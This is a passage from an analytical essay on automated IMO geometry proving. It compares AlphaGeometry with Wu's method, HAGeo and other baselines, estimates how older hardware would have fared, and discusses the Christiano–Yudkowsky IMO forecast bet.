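Sinha and colleagues obtained the scores for the old software on a newer computer, a laptop with an AMD Ryzen 7 5800H processor from 2021. Assuming that computers double in speed every two years gives a rough idea of what this means for earlier dates. This rule of thumb overstates recent progress, so it makes the older machines look slower than they were. The memory figures are also rough, and refer to ordinary desktop computers.

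| Year of computer | Times slower than the laptop | Time for a five-second proof | Time for the three-minute proof | Typical memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 32 | under 3 minutes | 1.6 hours | 4 GB |
| 2000 | about 1,450 | 2 hours | 3 days | 128 MB |
| 1988 | about 93,000 | 5 days | 6 months | a few MB |

Wu's method solved fourteen of its fifteen problems within five seconds, so the slower computers of 2011 would hardly have mattered. Even on a computer from 2000, those fourteen would have fitted easily into the 48 hours per problem that Trinh and colleagues allowed.

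Memory is the more serious limit. If JGEX ran with Java's usual default, it could use about 4 GB on the laptop, as much as a good desktop computer had in total in 2011. Sinha and colleagues don't report how much memory the successful proofs needed. It may have been far less than the limit, since nearly every run either finished almost at once or ran out of memory. If many proofs had nearly filled the memory, more of them would probably have taken a minute or two. The exception is the fourth problem of 2015, which took three minutes and is the one an older computer would be most likely to fail to prove.

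JGEX's memory limit is a setting, so anyone could easily check this by reducing it to 128 MB, running the released files again and counting the proofs it still finds. If it still finds most of them, the case for an entry around 2000 becomes much stronger. Without that test, 2011 is plausible, 2000 is possible, and 1988 is very unlikely.

The other objection is that nobody had run the test. Novotný's 2004 thesis came closest. His score of 65%, on a computer of the time, is above 51%, the lower edge of the human range on the thirty problems. But he had added conditions by hand, and the average contestant might have scored more than 51% on his problems. His result makes it more believable that provers entered the human range early, but it doesn't establish when.

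An untested ability should count when measuring how quickly algorithms and computers improve, but not when measuring how much warning people get, because an ability that nobody has noticed gives no warning. The second measure should use the date of the first published score. By that measure, machines entered the range in January 2024, which left almost nobody time to prepare for what came next.

### How long machines took in other skills

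Other fields have the same gaps in their records. AI Impacts could not date the start of the human range for Go, because early programs didn't play in tournaments and so had no ratings. It relied on informed guesses from the developer of a successful Go program and from a Go wiki, and listed the date as "before 1987" and the traversal time as "over 30 years". An equally cautious entry for geometry would read "January 2024 at the latest, possibly by 2011".

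The choice of start and end dates can change the measured time by years, even when the historical record is good. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives 49 years, from 1957 to 2006. One chart puts a chess program at a beginner's rating of 800 in 1957, while another has a machine above 1,000 in about 1950. AI Impacts chose the later date, partly to avoid exaggerating the width of the human range. In 2006 the program Rybka had a higher rating than any person, but Deep Blue had already beaten the world champion in a match in 1997. Other combinations of these dates would give between 40 and 56 years.

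Those figures matter for an argument about AI in general. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* discusses the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that all human minds occupy a narrow band on the scale of possible intelligence, which might lead one to expect machines to cross it quickly. The record in games suggests a slower crossing. Machines took decades in chess, Go and draughts, and AI Impacts (2020) gives over thirty years for draughts. AI Impacts concedes that most of its examples are board games and that progress in other skills could be different.

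The average IMO contestant is already an expert, so the most useful comparison for olympiad geometry is the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, where the record of machine performance also starts among experts. Machines took two or three years to go from the level of lower-level champions to beating the best. The page's estimate for the whole human range is at least a decade, since the distance from beginner to champion is probably several times larger. Crossing only the expert part of the range in under a year would still be fast, and taking thirteen years would be slow.

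In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, Grace (2015) uses the games to argue that general AI will also take some time to get from minimal competence to the level of an AI researcher. She allows for exceptions, mainly easy or narrow problems such as arithmetic. Olympiad geometry may be one of them. Siddharth Bhat, who co-wrote the Wu re-run, compares it to a chess endgame, with little room for variation. If he is right, even a real jump from 10 to 25 is weak evidence against Grace's general argument.

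### Three questions and their baselines

Much of the disagreement about AlphaGeometry comes from using one baseline to answer several questions. These are the scores that bear on each:

| Question | Relevant scores on IMO-AG-30 | AlphaGeometry's lead, or the network's gain |
|---|---|---|
| What could the best software available in 2023 do? | Wu's method 15; with the old deductive database perhaps 18; with its heuristics at most 23 | 10, perhaps 7, at least 2 |
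| What could a method without a neural network do, given equal effort? | Random points 24 or 25; HAGeo 28 | None on the published scores |
| What does a network add to a given engine? | AlphaGeometry's engine, 18 to 25; AlphaGeometry2's, 25 to 28; GenesisGeo's, 26 to 28 or 29 | 7; 3; 2 or 3 |

The row on existing software omits the scores of 18 for DD+AR with heuristics and 21 for Wu's method with DD+AR because both depend on AR. Methods without a neural network could reach these scores in early 2024, though the two scores did not take equal effort.

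"Equal effort" is hard to define. Duan and colleagues wrote their heuristics almost two years after AlphaGeometry, when they could consult its results, its successor's improvements and the test problems. AlphaGeometry's developers had none of this information, but they had far more computing power. HAGeo shows that a score of 28 doesn't require a neural network, but not which approach would have reached that score first if two equally funded teams had started from the deductive database in 2021.

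Measuring the network's contribution requires keeping the engine the same, which rules out the tie between AlphaGeometry and random points. The three comparisons in the last row meet this condition, although the amount of search varies. On the two newer engines, heuristics alone solve 25 or 26 problems, which leaves at most 8% of the human range for a network to gain. A network could therefore be much better at choosing points and still score only slightly higher on this test.

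The date of a method also matters more than the date of the paper that tests it. Sinha and colleagues published their score in April 2024, but Wu's method and JGEX were already old, so the score is evidence of what was possible earlier. HAGeo is a newer method, and Duan and colleagues say that AlphaGeometry inspired its engine, so its score doesn't show what a researcher could have achieved with the software available in 2015.

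A traversal can reasonably start when there is a program that someone could have run without inventing anything. The mathematics in HAGeo is probably all old, and someone could probably have written it in 2005, but many inventions could have been made long before they were. If a traversal started when the necessary ideas existed, nearly every traversal would last decades, and the measurement would no longer separate fast progress from slow.

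### Baselines in the hands of competitors

A method's score has varied a good deal with the team that ran it. On the set of thirty problems, Wu's method has scored 10 and 15. HAGeo's heuristics solved 28 of the same problems when their developers ran them and 26 in the GenesisGeo team's version, which used a different engine. On the larger set of harder problems, AlphaGeometry has scored 177 and 112.

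This can happen without bad faith, because a team naturally puts more work into its own program than into a rival's. Researchers can also have a motive to raise a baseline's score. Sinha and colleagues wanted to show that people had underrated Wu's method, so they had good reason to look for every extra problem it could solve. But a proof found by a sound program is hard to dismiss as the result of favourable settings, so the higher of two scores for the same prover is usually the better guide to what it can do.

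The clearest exception is DD+AR. Sinha and colleagues ran the published code and got 14, the same as the original score. Wu's method had no such package of translated problems and settings, and two teams prepared their own. AlphaGeometry's code was also public, but the groups that ran it on the larger set used different amounts of search. Others can check a baseline only if it has a fixed search budget as well as public code and data.

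The two scores for Wu's method differ by five problems. On the same test, trained networks beat good heuristics by two or three problems on the newer engines. An error in a baseline can therefore easily be larger than the effect being measured.

### Why a forecast set geometry aside

A well-known forecast treated geometry as a special case two years before AlphaGeometry. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Yudkowsky disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance. In November 2021 they looked for a prediction they would disagree on, and chose AI performance at the IMO. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

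Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the single hardest problem in one of those years. He defined the hardest problem in advance as problem 6, the last of the contest. He would use problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

Christiano explains in the comments why the post excludes geometry. A reader warned him that the IMO chooses problems without regard to whether they are hard for machines. He agreed, and named geometry and inequalities in three variables as types where many problems are "easy for machines and hard for humans". He expected that someone who tried hard enough could solve most IMO geometry problems without any AI, including those that require insight from a person. One alternative version of the rule he considered put combinatorics first, followed by number theory, algebra, and geometry.

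The Manifold forecasting question *Will the first AI to get IMO gold have human-coded real quantifier elimination?* suggests that Christiano may have singled out geometry for a more theoretical reason, Tarski's result that an algorithm can in principle decide any such geometry problem once it is written in coordinates. This fits what Christiano wrote, but his own claim was about what programs could do in practice with some effort.

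A commenter with experience on the jury of another hard contest, the Romanian Master of Mathematics, went further and said it was "extremely likely" that a program could already solve most IMO geometry. He thought the main difficulty was translating the text into algebra. He explained that juries don't worry about a calculation that would take good contestants more than a few hours, but a computer can still do it. On a paper with two geometry problems, a program that solved both would have 14 points. Solving one easy combinatorics problem and one from algebra or number theory could then put gold within reach.

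These were opinions, and nobody in the discussion cited a systematic test. The later re-run suggests the opinions were somewhat too optimistic about the available software, since Wu's method solved 15 of the 30 problems, or 58% of those that JGEX could express. Still, they were much closer to that score than to the 10 that AlphaGeometry's paper reported for the method. Someone who shared Christiano's view in 2022 would have found a machine score of 25 less surprising than the press did in 2024.

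The exclusion was easy to forget. In April 2024 a commenter on the same post wrote that Yudkowsky seemed "on track to win", citing the new score of 27 out of 30 on IMO geometry and crediting it to a system with a language model. But the advance from 25 to 27 came from Wu's method, and geometry was the subject where Christiano already expected machines to do well. The score was evidence about the one or two geometry problems on a six-problem paper, but it provided little evidence about combinatorics, which Christiano expected to be much harder for machines.

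Yudkowsky's side won in 2025, when general language models reached gold, and Christiano accepted the result. His terms, quoted on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?*, allowed formal proofs in any system as well as ordinary prose, and gave no partial credit. A sufficiently formal algebraic proof would presumably have counted, even if it was unreadable. A winning system could therefore have used a classical prover, and a forecaster who ignored such provers would have underestimated the chance of gold.

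### Did the milestone overstate neural progress?

Those who credit classical methods with much of the progress can point to algebraic reasoning (AR), which added nine problems to the heuristic prover's total before the network added seven. They can also point to AlphaGeometry's tie with a prover that added points at random. In April 2024, Sinha and colleagues wrote that purely traditional methods might outperform AlphaGeometry. Twenty months later a prover without a network outperformed it, although that prover's engine owed too much to AlphaGeometry to be called purely traditional.

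On this view, the headline comparison of 25 with 10 led people to credit a neural network with a gain that came largely from better symbolic software and a weak run of an old method. The forecasts fit this view, since people who thought about algebraic provers in 2022 expected machines to do well at geometry without a breakthrough in machine learning.

Defenders of the milestone can reply that a list of solved problems leaves out what was new about AlphaGeometry. It produced proofs that an olympiad coach could read and mark. Its network learned where to add points by training on random figures, without human proofs, and it beat the only heuristics anyone had tried on AlphaGeometry's engine. Later provers with trained networks solved all thirty problems, and AlphaGeometry2's shortlist proof used thirteen added points. The engine that made the later non-neural results possible also came out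 of the AlphaGeometry project.

Readability is the weaker part of this reply, because it is an advantage of synthetic provers in general, with or without a network. The point about the engine is correct and important for judging the team, since Trinh and colleagues advanced geometry proving by more than their network alone did. Accepting this point also means accepting that a good part of their advance was not neural.

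The remaining claim is that the recipe transfers to other fields. The recipe is to generate random examples, let an engine derive their consequences, and train a network on the steps the engine could not have found alone. Olšák gave a reason to value transfer in 2019, in the discussion that Commelin started, when he said he preferred synthetic methods because the algebraic ones could not be generalised to other fields. HAGeo's heuristics have a similar limit. They look for points where several lines and circles happen to meet in a drawing, so they can't be used in most of mathematics, where there is no drawing to inspect.

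The scores therefore support the critics on the narrow question of how much the network added in olympiad geometry. They do not show whether the method has value beyond those scores, because people can write good heuristics for olympiad geometry in a page, which makes it a poor field for testing what learning can contribute. A better test would compare results with and without the network, using the same engine and search budget, in a subject where nobody knows which constructions to try.
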